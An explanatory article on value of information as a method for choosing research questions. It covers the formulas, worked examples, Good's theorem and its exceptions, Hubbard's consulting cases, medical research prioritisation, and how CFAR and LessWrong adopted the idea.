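# Value of information as a method for choosing research questions

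## How the value of information is calculated

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, the value of information (VoI) is the gain a decision-maker can expect from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing straight away. A question has a VoI of zero if no possible answer would change the choice. Researchers can use VoI to rank research questions by how much the answers would improve a decision, and to set the most that is worth spending on each one.

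Ranking questions by the value of information can give a very different order from ranking them by curiosity or by how far an answer would shift anyone's beliefs. For example, the television audience at a poker match sees every player's cards. This makes the match more fun to watch, but the information is worth no money to the audience because they have no bets to place. The players would pay a good deal for it.

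The mathematics is older than the name. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces the definition to a 1931 paper by the philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had worked out a version in notes he never published, and the statisticians David Blackwell and I. J. Good later gave their own. It entered decision analysis through two works of the 1960s. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, first published in 1961 and reissued in 2000, wanted methods for applying utility and subjective probability to ordinary sampling problems. Ronald Howard followed with a paper on the value of information in 1966. The formula, which Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, credits to Blackwell, Howard and Raiffa and Schlaifer, has two terms:

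VoI = Σ [P(answer) × expected value of the best action given that answer] − expected value of the best action now

To calculate the value of information (VoI), a researcher lists the possible answers to the question and gives each a probability. For each answer, the researcher revises the prior probabilities (those held before the evidence) into posterior ones (those held after it) and finds the action that would then have the highest expected value. VoI is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each answer, minus the expected value of the best action today. Because nobody knows the answer in advance, VoI is calculated for the question as a whole and includes dull answers as well as exciting ones.

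### A worked example

Luke Muehlhauser's summary of Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything* gives an example. A company is considering a $5 million advertising campaign that will make $40 million if it works and lose the full $5 million if it fails. The company's experts put the chance of failure at 40%.

Running the campaign is worth 60% × $40 million − 40% × $5 million = $22 million in expectation, and dropping it is worth nothing, so the company should run it. If the company could learn for certain beforehand whether the campaign would work, it would have a 60% chance of going ahead and making $40 million and a 40% chance of cancelling and losing nothing, which is worth $24 million in expectation. The $2 million difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), and no study of the campaign's prospects can be worth more than that.

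Expected opportunity loss gives the same figure with less calculation. It is the chance that a choice is wrong multiplied by the cost of being wrong. The expected loss is $2 million for running the campaign (40% × $5 million) and $24 million for rejecting it (60% × $40 million). The EVPI always equals the expected opportunity loss of the option that looks best now, because perfect information removes that loss. The summary of *How to Measure Anything* defines the value of a measurement as the difference between expected opportunity loss before and after it. This is correct only if each loss is for the option the company would choose at that point, and the loss after the measurement is averaged over the possible results.

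The investigation is worth less than a tenth of the expected profit, even though the campaign has a 40% chance of failure, because a success gains $40 million and a failure loses only $5 million. The campaign breaks even when the chance of success is 1 in 9, about 11%, since one win then pays for eight losses. That probability is the decision threshold, where the best action changes from one option to the other, and the company's starting estimate of 60% is well above it.

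### Imperfect tests

The value of a particular study that could give a wrong result is its expected value of sample information (EVSI). It depends mostly on whether the result could move the estimate across the decision threshold. Two hypothetical tests of the campaign, a telephone survey and a trial run in one city, illustrate this with made-up error rates. Each test either produces a warning flag or does not.

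| Test | Failures it flags | Successes it flags | Chance of success after a flag | Best action after a flag | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey | 80% | 10% | 16% | Run the campaign | $0 |
| City trial | 90% | 5% | 8% | Cancel | $0.6 million |
| Perfect test | 100% | 0% | 0% | Cancel | $2 million |

The survey is informative in the everyday sense, but it has no value for this decision because the campaign runs whatever the result. A flag lowers the chance of success from 60% to 16%, and a clean result raises it to 87%, but both are above the 11% threshold for running the campaign. The city trial is only a little more accurate, but a flag from it lowers the chance of success below the threshold.

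Cancelling after a flag saves $5 million if the flag is right and forfeits $40 million if it is wrong. If a test flags a share s of failures and a share f of successes, cancelling on a flag is worth 2s − 24f, in millions of dollars, which is how the values in the last column are calculated. If the result is negative, the company ignores the flag and the test is worth zero. False alarms cost so much that a test that caught every failure would still be worth nothing if it also flagged one success in twelve.

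A much less accurate test can be valuable when the decision is closer to its threshold. *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, a set of MIT lecture slides by de Neufville, uses the example of deciding whether to wear a raincoat when the chance of rain is 40%. Wearing the coat scores 5 points in rain and −2 in dry weather; going without scores −10 and 4. Wearing it is the better choice, with an expected score of 0.8. Perfect foresight would raise that to 4.4, so the EVPI is 3.6. A forecast that is right only 70% of the time is worth 0.74 points on the slides' rounded figures (0.72 without rounding). It has value because a dry forecast lowers the chance of rain to 22%, below the threshold of about 29% for wearing the coat, and so changes the decision.

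De Neufville is wary of such calculations because they require an assumed probability for every result of a test nobody has yet run, and the answer can be wrong if those assumptions are bad, even when the arithmetic is correct. He recommends first working out the EVPI, which is easy, and rejecting any test that costs more than that. As a rule of thumb, he also recommends rejecting any test that costs more than half the EVPI. Hubbard is stricter, often aiming to spend about 10% of the EVPI on a measurement and sometimes as little as 2%, partly because the first few observations tend to change the value of further ones.

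### Quantities that vary over a range

Most uncertain quantities can take many values. In a second version of the advertising example, a marketing expert is 90% confident that the campaign will sell between 100,000 and 1 million units. Each unit brings in $25, so the campaign needs 200,000 sales to recover its $5 million. The calculation divides the range into thousands of slices, multiplies the loss in each slice by the slice's probability, and adds up the results. Only slices below 200,000 units add to the total, because above that point running the campaign was the right choice.

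With a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average forecast is 550,000 units and the chance of a loss is about 10%. Multiplying that chance by the average loss when one occurs, about $3.2 million, gives an EVPI of roughly $325,000. The summary of *How to Measure Anything* gives a similar figure, about $337,000, although one reader commented that the spreadsheet it links to does not produce that figure. The shape of the curve changes the EVPI by more than the difference between those two figures. About 2% of this curve lies below zero sales, which is impossible, and counting those cases as zero sales lowers the EVPI to about $269,000.

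The position of the break-even point matters far more than either. If the campaign cost $13.75 million, it would need 550,000 sales to break even, which is in the middle of the expert's range. The EVPI would then be about $2.7 million, eight times as much, even though the expert would be no more uncertain than before.

### How much a single observation can be worth

Perfect information is usually unobtainable, but imperfect information can often provide most of its value. Suppose a friend sticks chewing gum to one face of a coin and offers a bet that costs $12 and pays $24 if the coin lands gum side down. The bettor doesn't know how gum affects a coin toss and treats every possible bias as equally likely. Without more information, the expected profit from playing is zero.

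The friend now offers to flip the coin once before the bettor decides. If it lands gum side down, the estimated chance that it will do so again rises to two thirds, and the bet is worth $4. If it lands the other way, the chance falls to one third and the bettor declines. The two results are equally likely, so the flip is worth $2. Someone who knew the coin's exact bias would bet only when it was favourable and would make $3 on average, so one flip is worth two thirds as much as knowing the exact bias.

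The flip has to come before the decision. If the bettor must commit first, the same flip is worth nothing.

A second practice flip adds no value. If the first flip is favourable and the second is unfavourable, the estimate only returns to a half, where playing and declining are equally good, so changing the decision gains nothing. Three flips together are worth $2.40.

### Good's theorem and its exceptions

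None of these values came out negative, and in 1967 Good proved that, under standard assumptions, none can. Someone who maximises expected value and updates by the rules of probability never expects to do worse by taking free information before a choice. Intuitively, they can always ignore the answer and do what they would have done anyway. They expect to do strictly better unless a single action is best whatever the answer turns out to be.

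Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to the order of two operations. An informed chooser picks the best action for each possible answer and then adds up the results, while an uninformed chooser adds up the results first and then picks one action for all the answers. The informed chooser's expected result is at least as good, because a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. This holds only on average, and a particular answer can still mislead. The city trial above has a 3% chance of leading the company to cancel a campaign that would have made $40 million.

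The proof rests on assumptions that can fail. One is that gathering the information doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, but uses it up by lighting it to check.

Another assumption is that the decision-maker will certainly reason correctly about what they learn. Neth imagines Ann, who may bet on the second flip of a coin of unknown bias after seeing the first. If the first lands heads, the right estimate for heads on the second is two thirds, and a small bet that wins or loses $1 is then worth 33 cents. But Ann suspects that she might overreact, become 90% sure of heads, and instead take a bet that wins $2 or loses $10. At the correct estimate of two thirds, that bet is worth −$2. (At exactly 90% the two bets are worth the same, so she would have to be slightly surer than that to prefer the larger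 one.) If she puts the chance of overreacting above one in seven, she should expect to do better by not looking. Neth proves more generally that, given some technical assumptions, anyone with any doubt about their own updating will face some possible choice in which free information has negative expected value. The same reasoning can justify grading essays without seeing the students' names, or declining a medical test whose ambiguous result would probably lead to needless treatment.

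Information can also leave a person worse off because of how others react to their having it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* illustrates this with a game from the economist Martin Osborne, in which two players do not know which of two states they are in. The second player has a safe move and two risky ones, each of which has a high payoff in only one of the states. When neither player knows the state, the second player makes the safe move, the first player cooperates, and both get 2. If the second player learns the state and the first player knows this, the first player no longer expects the safe move and chooses a defensive option. The second player then gets at most 1.5. The second player cannot avoid this loss by ignoring the information, because the first player would not believe that they would ignore it.

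Another exception arises when information is correlated with what one will later do. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. If you may look inside before choosing, you will then want to take both, whatever you see, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms shows that this is a reason to refuse the free look in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly as evidence about the world. The problem does not arise in the theory Good used, because the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act.

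Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, add that the theorem does not hold for people whose beliefs are ranges of probability instead of single numbers, under the plausible existing rules for making decisions with such beliefs. Neth's is the hardest of these exceptions for an ordinary researcher to set aside, because it requires no opponent or predictor, only the well-documented human habit of giving new evidence too much or too little weight.

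### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Even where the theorem holds, weak studies often have zero value. In the advertising example, a test that is equally accurate whether the campaign would succeed or fail is worth nothing at 50% accuracy, where it is a coin toss, and still nothing at 70% or 90%. Only above about 92% can a bad result push the chance of success below 1 in 9, and from there each further percentage point of accuracy adds $260,000 to the test's value.

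In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates those conditions. With no information, the best action must be the same for every signal. As information increases from zero, the best action and the probabilities of the possible signals must change smoothly. If information has any value in such a case, its marginal value must increase over some range. Buyers should therefore purchase a substantial amount or none, and people will tend to specialise in producing information.

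The result does not apply to the gum-covered coin, because the bettor starts out exactly indifferent and the slightest evidence tips the choice. Radner and Stiglitz also pointed out that whether a small amount of information has value depends on how one measures the amount. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures it by how far beliefs can be expected to move, and lets the decision-maker pick the most useful study of each size. On that measure even the first small amount has positive value, because the decision-maker can choose a study that has a small chance of giving a decisive answer. A 1% chance of learning for certain whether the campaign would work is worth $20,000 to the company, while a test that always gives a result, with 90% accuracy, is worth nothing.

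## What happened when organisations calculated it

Douglas Hubbard, the consultant behind the advertising example, has turned the value of information into a procedure he calls Applied Information Economics. A client starts with a decision, lists the variables that bear on it, and states how uncertain it is about each one. Hubbard calculates what it would be worth to learn more about each variable, and the client measures the one where learning more is worth the most. They repeat both steps until no remaining variable is worth the cost of measuring, and then the client decides.

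### From a decision to a ranked list of questions

Defining the decision can take work. The US Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to know which of seven proposed IT security projects were justified, but nobody had thought through what "IT security" meant. After some questioning, they defined it as fewer and less severe virus attacks, break-ins and disasters, whose costs they could estimate.

Hubbard then asks the client's experts for ranges they are 90% sure contain the true values. Most people's ranges are far too narrow. In Clearer Thinking's *Measuring everything that matters* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubbard says that before training, people's ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. His training takes about half a day, according to Analytics' *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’* (2014), an article he co-wrote. People answer trivia questions, see how often they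 were wrong, and try again. They also imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if their range contains the right answer and spinning a dial that gives them a 90% chance of winning $1,000. Anyone who prefers the dial is less than 90% sure and should widen the range.

Hubbard's firm has trained more than 2,000 people to judge how likely they are to be right. By the end, about 80% of them are statistically indistinguishable, on test questions, from someone who is right exactly as often as they expect to be. Their business forecasts could still be worse.

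Overconfident experts give ranges that are too narrow, which makes research look less valuable than it is. If the marketing expert's 90% range in the advertising example had only a 50% chance of containing the true value, the EVPI would be about $1.25 million instead of $269,000.

Another of Hubbard's examples shows how the ranking works. A manufacturer can lease a machine for a year for $400,000. It expects to save $24 on each of 25,000 units, or $600,000, but there is a 14% chance that the savings will not cover the lease. The table gives the experts' range for each variable and the value of learning that variable alone, calculated by treating every range as a bell curve.

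| Variable | 90% range | Value of learning it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Units produced in the year | 15,000 to 35,000 | $5,700 |
| Maintenance savings per unit | $10 to $20 | $100 |
| Labour savings per unit | −$2 to $8 | $100 |
| Raw material savings per unit | $3 to $9 | Less than $1 |

The manufacturer should look into production first. Hubbard's usual limit of 10% of the EVPI would allow it to spend about $570.

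Learning all four variables would be worth about $10,600, much more than the sum of their separate values. If production is near 25,000 units, the lease almost certainly pays whatever the exact savings per unit, but if production is nearer 17,000, whether the lease pays depends on those savings. A variable that looks worthless at first can therefore become valuable after another is measured, which is a good reason to recalculate after each measurement, as Hubbard does.

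A small measurement can be enough to make a decision. In another example, a company should invest in remote meetings if its median employee spends more than 7% of their time travelling to meetings that could be held remotely. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is $15,000, so Hubbard would spend about $1,500 on measurement. If the company samples ten employees at random and nine are above 7%, the chance that the median is below 7% is only about 0.6%, assuming that every split of the workforce between above and below 7% seemed equally likely beforehand. The company can then decide to invest, even though it still has a poor idea of the exact figure.

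### Measurement inversion

By 1999 Hubbard had analysed about 20 major IT investments, each with 40 to 80 variables. The vast majority had an information value of zero. The few with high values were routinely ones the client had never measured, while the variables clients spent the most time on usually had little or no value. Hubbard calls this pattern measurement inversion, and he later saw it in another 40 projects, in fields such as military logistics, the environment and venture capital. By 2014 he had done more than 80 analyses, with consistent results.

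Hubbard says that clients in IT projects spend more time measuring costs than benefits, although they are more uncertain about the benefits. Two of the most valuable variables to measure are the chance that the client will cancel the project and how quickly people will start using the new system. Both affect every benefit. Clients almost never measure them, and the chance of cancellation is usually missing from the business case.

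Hubbard's starkest case is a British insurance company that used "function points", a measure of software complexity used to predict how much work a program will take to write. The company employed three or four people full time to count them, and had kept records of more than 300 projects. Hubbard compared the predictions with the work the projects actually took. The counts changed the project managers' initial estimates, but on average the new estimates were no more accurate.

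Hubbard concludes that the counting added no value. That goes slightly too far, because averaging two equally accurate estimates that err in different ways can give a better estimate than either alone. But the counting was the largest measurement effort in the company's IT department, and nobody there seems to have checked whether it worked.

The wider pattern may not reflect as badly on clients as it seems to. Information value is the value of learning *more*, so a company that has tracked its development costs for years would gain little from measuring them again, even if the earlier measurements were worth a great deal. One reader of *How to Measure Anything* made this point in the comments on the summary. Another noted that if most variables have almost no information value, a company that chose what to measure at random would mostly measure those. To show that clients choose badly, Hubbard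 would need to know what each variable was worth before anyone had measured it.

The evidence also comes entirely from Hubbard's own clients and models. He has acknowledged that his clients select themselves, and that the inversion might occur only in decisions that managers already find difficult.

Hubbard accepts part of the criticism, agreeing that familiar variables are less uncertain because clients have measured them for so long. He thinks clients keep measuring them out of habit, starting from what they know how to measure and rarely asking what they should measure. They may also assume that a very uncertain quantity would take a lot of data to estimate, when the first few observations reduce uncertainty the most. Once a sample is large, halving the error takes four times as much data. A reader suggested another reason from their own workplace, that an uninformative measurement is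 safer because an informative one might reveal that people are not doing their jobs.

If the variables a client hasn't measured are now the valuable ones, the client should measure them next, whether or not the earlier measurements were a mistake.

### When the rules require a study

Kleinmuntz and Willis calculated the value of detailed terrorism assessments of infrastructure sites in California for the US Department of Homeland Security. The state has hundreds of these sites, too many to assess all of them in detail. Kleinmuntz and Willis asked terrorism experts for quick ratings of how likely an attack on each site was, how likely it was to succeed, and how many deaths and how much economic damage it would cause. They combined these ratings with existing data on the cost and effectiveness of protecting each site.

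The worst attack in the ratings would do $6 billion of harm, counting each life as $6 million. Yet the most valuable detailed assessment was worth only $1.1 million. The quick ratings had already made it obvious that the department should protect some sites and leave others alone, and a detailed assessment was unlikely to change those decisions.

Kleinmuntz and Willis then considered what would happen if the department had to assess a site in detail before protecting it. The highest value rose to $840 million, but most of this was the value of the protection.

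For example, suppose that protecting a site costs $20 million, with a 99% chance of preventing $100 million of expected damage and a 1% chance of preventing none. Protecting the site straight away is worth $79 million on average. An assessment that reveals which case is true raises this to $79.2 million, because the department saves its $20 million in the 1% of cases where protection is useless. The assessment is therefore worth $0.2 million. But if the rules forbid protection without an assessment, the department's only alternative is to do nothing, so the assessment appears to be worth the whole $79.2 million. The department could get $79 million of that by changing the rule and protecting the site without an assessment.

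### Research funding in medicine

A medical finding can change the treatment of many thousands of people. Health economists therefore calculate the EVPI for one patient and multiply it by the number of patients who will face the same decision. To measure health and money in the same units, they put a price on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health.

*Value of Information Analysis within a Stakeholder-Driven Research Prioritization Process* (Carlson, Thariani and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to cancer tests that an American clinical trials group might study, valuing a QALY at $150,000. For a set of tumour markers that might reveal a recurrence of breast cancer, the researchers put the chance that the current decision about using them was wrong at 43%, and the average cost of a wrong decision at $11,700 per patient. They expected 416,746 patients over ten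 years, which gives an EVPI of about $2.1 billion. For a genetic test to guide drug treatment in advanced lung cancer, the chance of error was 11%, the average cost was $1,600 and the number of patients was 170,253. The EVPI was $33 million, about a sixtieth of the figure for the tumour markers.

The project's 13 outside advisers, who included doctors, insurers and patient advocates, had ranked the lung cancer test above the breast cancer markers. They reversed the order after seeing estimates that research on the markers was worth far more. Some had thought of the markers as an old technology that doctors used inappropriately, and had not realised how much there was to gain from studying them. The health system was wasting money on the markers if they were useless, but many women stood to benefit if they worked.

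The exercise took seven months and cost about $250,000. This is far less than $2.1 billion, but the larger figure is an upper limit that no real trial would reach. It also assumes that doctors would act on the answer. Minelli and Baio (2015) point out in *Value of Information* that doctors sometimes treat the same condition differently because they have not taken up existing research, and that more research is a poor remedy for this.

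### What the funders did with the numbers

The best record of a research body using VoI in its decisions comes from SWOG, a large cancer trials network funded by the US National Cancer Institute. Carlson, Kim and colleagues calculated the EVSI of nine proposed trials between February 2015 and December 2016 (*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, 2018). The executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, then scored it again after seeing the calculation.

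The nine values ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. The negative values were mainly due to the price of new drugs. A successful trial could lead doctors to adopt a drug that cost more than its benefits were worth at $150,000 per QALY. Good's theorem rules out negative values when whoever acts on the information has the same goal as whoever values it, but here the doctors cared about health, while the calculation also included treatment costs. When the researchers left out those costs, all nine values were positive.

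The committee changed its scores for eight of the nine proposals but none of its decisions to approve or reject them. Seven of the eight scores got worse, including those of two proposals with positive values, and a proposal's value was not significantly associated with the change in its score. With no comparison group, it is hard to rule out that the members would have given most proposals worse scores on a second look anyway. The $16.4 billion proposal, for cancers whose original site is unknown, scored a poor 4 both times, while a colorectal cancer trial valued at −$1.1 billion finished joint best.

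Some investigators objected that the method penalised them for drug prices they did not control, and others that it put rare cancers at a disadvantage. The researchers responded by adding one version that left out treatment costs and another that gave results per patient. The objections were reasonable, but each new version gave the committee another ranking to choose from. Of the 12 members who answered a survey at the end, five supported adding the calculations to the review process, two opposed it and five were neutral.

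The British experience was similar. In *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* (2004), Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues tried VoI with the National Health Service's programme for assessing treatments, on topics such as screening for an eye disease and manual therapy for asthma. They finished every analysis within the programme's normal timetable, using about six weeks of researcher time per topic. According to Carlson and colleagues, the British committees found the results interesting and potentially useful, but the results did not affect their decisions.

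Health economists have kept developing the method. In 2020 a task force of ISPOR, their professional society, published an introduction to it, *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, by Fenwick, Steuten, Knies and others. Minelli and Baio found that regulators increasingly used VoI to decide whether to adopt treatments, but that the bodies that commission research used it much less. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a review published in February 2026, found no study that reported an EVSI. Analysts had estimated which uncertainties mattered, but not what any particular study would be worth.

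A simpler version may be easier to adopt. Trial Forge, an initiative to improve how researchers run clinical trials, added a VoI criterion to its guidance in January 2026. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* covers research on trial methods, such as ways to recruit participants, and measures value in extra recruits, which avoids argument about the monetary value of health. It encourages further research on a recruitment method if that could yield at least 4.71 extra recruits per 1,000 participants. That benchmark is the median for all existing methods, so about half of them meet it by definition. A funder can use the criterion to decide which methods to study first, but not to judge whether any of them is worth the money.

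These calculations show that the value of answering different questions can vary greatly, even among questions experts have shortlisted. They are much weaker evidence that using VoI leads to better results. Carlson and colleagues measured scores and opinions, but did not follow patients to see whether the highly valued trials did more good. Hubbard's records show what his clients should have measured according to his models, but do not compare the clients' results with those of similar organisations that decided in the usual way.

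David Manheim, who wrote a dissertation on VoI, thinks it should guide nearly every question that matters, but that most people will be happier if they never use the full quantitative methods. He recommends spending five seconds on whether more information would help, and getting it if it is easy to get. If it is unclear what to find out, he suggests spending five minutes on a short list of questions: what the decision is, which unknowns matter to it, whether knowing more would change it, how one could find out, and whether the answer would be worth the time and money. The last answer is usually obvious, and he suggests putting in numbers only when it isn't. Six weeks of analysis can make sense before a trial that costs millions, but few people have that long to choose what to look into next.

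## How CFAR and LessWrong turned it into a habit

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning well that grew out of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was set up in 2012 to teach the forum's ideas at residential workshops. People at both wanted a version of VoI quick enough for everyday choices, such as whether to take a medical test or try a new way of working.

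CFAR and LessWrong did not get the idea of VoI from Hubbard. Muehlhauser's summary of Hubbard's book, *How to Measure Anything*, appeared on LessWrong in August 2013 and refers readers to three earlier posts there on VoI, two from November 2011 and one from May 2012. Dan, a member of CFAR's staff, commented that VoI was already familiar on LessWrong and the subject of a CFAR class when he read the book, but he thought the book had helped him remember to ask whether a piece of information would change what he did. Hubbard's method for training people to give accurate ranges may have been less familiar. Another LessWrong post, *How to calibrate your confidence intervals*, introduced it because its author had heard that most people there and at CFAR did not know of it.

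### From an idea to a reflex

Vaniver, a graduate student in operations research, brought the coin bet and the California terrorism study to LessWrong in one of the November 2011 posts. He also described finding a tick on his arm, pulling it off, and then looking up the right way to remove one, when it was too late to use the answer.

He next considered a blood test for Lyme disease, which some ticks carry. The advice was not to test people who still had no symptoms after 30 days. Without symptoms, a positive result was likely enough to be false that treatment might still not be worthwhile, so the test had a VoI of zero. Waiting to see whether a rash or fever appeared was free and could change what he did. A negative test might have brought peace of mind, but Vaniver counts that separately from VoI.

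Kaj Sotala (2011), in *5-second level case study*, liked the idea but doubted he would remember to use it. He looked for feelings that could remind him and found hesitation before a big decision and nagging doubt before a smaller one. He first thought of responding to them with a conscious VoI calculation, but admitted he was too lazy to do it.

In his simpler procedure, he pictures the possible consequences of an action and asks whether it matters much which one happens. If it does, and several of them would be unsurprising, he asks whether more information would make any of them more surprising. If so, he waits and finds out more. Otherwise he acts on his current best guess, or flips a coin if the options are close. When he applied the procedure to revealing something embarrassing in a public conversation, he concluded that he should hold back and first see how the other person reacted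 to similar topics.

The procedure leaves out the cost of finding out, and it can recommend useless research. The telephone survey in the advertising example passes every step because success and failure matter a great deal, neither would be a surprise, and a warning flag would make success much less likely. But the company should run the campaign whatever the survey finds. Earlier in the post, Sotala included the condition that the information might change his choice, but he left it out of the final steps.

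### Eight experiments on one person

In May 2012 the writer Gwern posted VoI calculations for eight experiments on himself, mostly with drugs and supplements. The calculations took him all afternoon, partly because he found he did not know how to do them.

One concerned melatonin, a sleep aid that cost him $10 a year and that he was 80% sure worked. He would keep taking it unless he learned that it did not work, in which case he would save $10 a year indefinitely. Those savings are worth $205 today, discounted at 5% a year, so the EVPI was 20% × $205 = $41. His experiment had about a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, so he took a tenth off the EVPI and valued the experiment at $37. At the minimum wage of $7 an hour, that would pay for about five hours of work, but he had spent 10 to 15.

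Taking a tenth off the EVPI is a mistake, because a test that is 90% reliable can be worth much less than 90% of it. If the experiment had found no effect, there would still have been about a 29% chance that melatonin worked. Gwern credited melatonin with cutting his sleep by 50 minutes a night, which is worth more than $2,000 a year at $7 an hour. At $10 a year, melatonin was worth taking even if it had only a 1% chance of working. The experiment was therefore worth nothing, because it could not have changed his decision to take it.

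Gwern's broader conclusion still holds: it is seldom worth testing something that takes little money or time and almost certainly works, but often worth testing something that takes a lot of either. Meditating for half an hour on most days took a lot of his time. He valued a year-long experiment on whether meditation reduced his need for sleep at $3,150, ten times the value of the time it might waste.

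He also ran experiments that he valued at nothing. One tested whether taking vitamin D in the morning improved his sleep. He would have kept taking it for other reasons after almost any result, but he ran the experiment because it was "cool and interesting".

### The CFAR class

CFAR's *Checklist of Rationality Habits* (July 2012) asks people when they last consciously thought about "information-value" in deciding whether to try something new or investigate a doubt. Answers range from "never" to "today/yesterday". In one of Yudkowsky's two examples, he bought a $20 exercise ball to see whether sitting on it would help his alertness or his back. In the other, he tried writing with a partner, after months of putting it off, because Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, kept nagging him about the value of information.

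By November 2012, VoI had its own one-hour session at a $3,900 workshop for entrepreneurs. CFAR promised to help them find "$20 investments that might return $2,000" and learn to try affordable experiments even if they would probably fail. A $20 trial that might return $2,000 is worth running if it has more than a 1% chance of success.

Hubbard used VoI to estimate how much a study was worth before a large commitment. People at CFAR mostly used it to justify trying something directly when it was cheap and easy to give up. A failed trial costs $20 once, while a successful one can bring benefits every day for years, so a person can benefit overall even if nearly every trial fails.

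In *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, Julia Galef (2013) described the class as teaching off-the-cuff calculations of whether trying something new was worth the time, money or risk. For example, someone who always asks for feedback by email might try asking in person. Other classes dealt with what stops people from trying things, including one on calming the body's stress response.

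In October 2013, CFAR invited people to a free practice session and described the class as teaching "small adjustments that produce big gains". Its example was that saving five minutes on a daily task saves nearly a week a year. That comes to 30 hours, so it must mean a working week. The example barely involves information, because someone who already knows how to save the five minutes has nothing to find out before doing it.

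Short trials also work best when the effect is large and appears quickly. Someone who sits on an exercise ball for a few days will learn whether it is uncomfortable, but not whether it makes them slightly more alert, because alertness varies from day to day. A person who judges by the first few days will give up some things that work and keep others that don't.

The separate class did not last, and *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) covers VoI in a short passage of "Units of Exchange", a class about trading time, money and effort against each other. Its example is a search for plane tickets. If the first ticket costs $1,500, most people glance down the page to see how much the others vary, and keep looking as long as another ten minutes might save them $500. If the chance of finding that saving is one in ten, the ten minutes are worth $50.

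The handbook gives Units of Exchange its highest confidence rating, "established and confirmed". That rating covers the economic principles and the advice drawn from them. It is not evidence that people who take the class make better decisions. CFAR's current sample schedule includes neither Units of Exchange nor a class on value of information, but it does have an evening of "cheap experiments", such as singing in public, and a class called "Finding Cruxes".

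### Cruxes

CFAR defines a crux as a reason for a belief such that, if the reason were false, you would change your mind. Looking for a crux makes people ask what would persuade them otherwise, whereas asking why they believe something usually leads them to arguments in its favour. In Double Crux, a core class in the 2021 handbook, two people who disagree look for a claim that is a crux for both of them, so that settling it would change one person's mind. CFAR's founders similarly settled an argument about what to call the organisation by having Galef try out names on about 120 people.

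Looking for a crux and calculating VoI both involve asking what would change your mind, but a crux concerns a belief and VoI concerns a choice. A warning from the telephone survey would convince a manager that the advertising campaign will probably fail, but the manager would still run it.

The reverse happens with the raincoat. You already expect a dry day but wear the coat to be safe. After a dry forecast, you still think the day will probably be dry, but now you leave the coat at home.

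A belief can also be a crux even if it is very unlikely to be false. If someone's choice of career rests on a belief that they are right to be 99.9% sure of, checking that belief would almost certainly be a waste of time.

### Where the questions come from

A VoI calculation needs a list of options and some idea of how good each one is. Vaniver thinks it best suits people who have done the background reading and are considering what else to find out. Someone choosing a career faces hundreds of possibilities and cannot predict what research on them will reveal. Vaniver suggests using aptitude tests and quick scores to cut the list to between six and twenty careers before researching any in depth. For example, someone who faints at the sight of blood doesn't need to look up surgeons' salaries. He thinks VoI is mostly useful at the start for deciding when to stop looking.

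Some questions get attention for bad reasons. Qiaochu Yuan's *Privileging the Question* (2013) gives the examples of gay marriage, gun control and immigration, which he thinks American media cover because they attract viewers, even though other questions matter more. Academics may likewise study whatever interested their supervisor or is easiest to publish. Someone can reason perfectly about gun control without noticing that another question deserves the time more. Yuan suggests asking, "What do I plan on doing with an answer to this question?", and for the worst questions the answer is often "nothing".

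One reader objected that academic research benefits society partly because its uses are hard to foresee. Yuan added a note exempting intellectual curiosity, especially about mathematics and science. When another reader asked why the exemption should not cover politics too, Yuan replied that few people seemed curious about gay marriage or gun control. A reader who was curious about when bans work and how institutions such as marriage change was told that those general questions would be better to discuss.

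Others defended working on less important problems. One argued that a hundred chemists should not all work on the most important problem in chemistry, because each should choose the biggest problem they are unusually well placed to solve. Yuan worried that this could become an excuse for never learning anything new.

Yuan's question is a fast way to find research questions with a VoI of zero, at least for the decisions a person can foresee, but it cannot rank the rest.

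### Paying to learn about unproven ideas

The philosopher Amanda Askell applied VoI to charity in *The Moral Value of Information* (2017). She argued that when two projects look equally good, donors, who usually prefer projects with more evidence behind them, should often fund the one with less, because they have more to learn from it.

Her argument depends on how easily new evidence would change an estimate. The estimated chance of heads on the next flip is 50% both for a coin that nobody has tested and for a coin that has landed heads on 500,000 of a million flips. Five heads in a row would raise the estimate a lot for the untested coin but barely change it for the other.

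Askell then imagines two diseases that doctors cannot tell apart. Two well-tested drugs each add ten years of life for patients with one disease and nothing for patients with the other, so either drug adds five years on average. A new drug, tested only once, treats both diseases and is equally likely to add two years or ten, an average of six. Each drug costs $100 per patient.

The new drug is the best choice on present evidence. A $5,000 trial would show which of the two possibilities is true. If it adds only two years, doctors can go back to an old drug and get five; if it adds ten, they can keep using it. The average rises from 6 years to 7.5. Spent on treatment instead, the $5,000 would pay for the new drug for 50 more patients and add 300 years of life. The trial does better than that once it guides the treatment of more than 200 patients. (Askell says 2,000, but her figures imply 200.)

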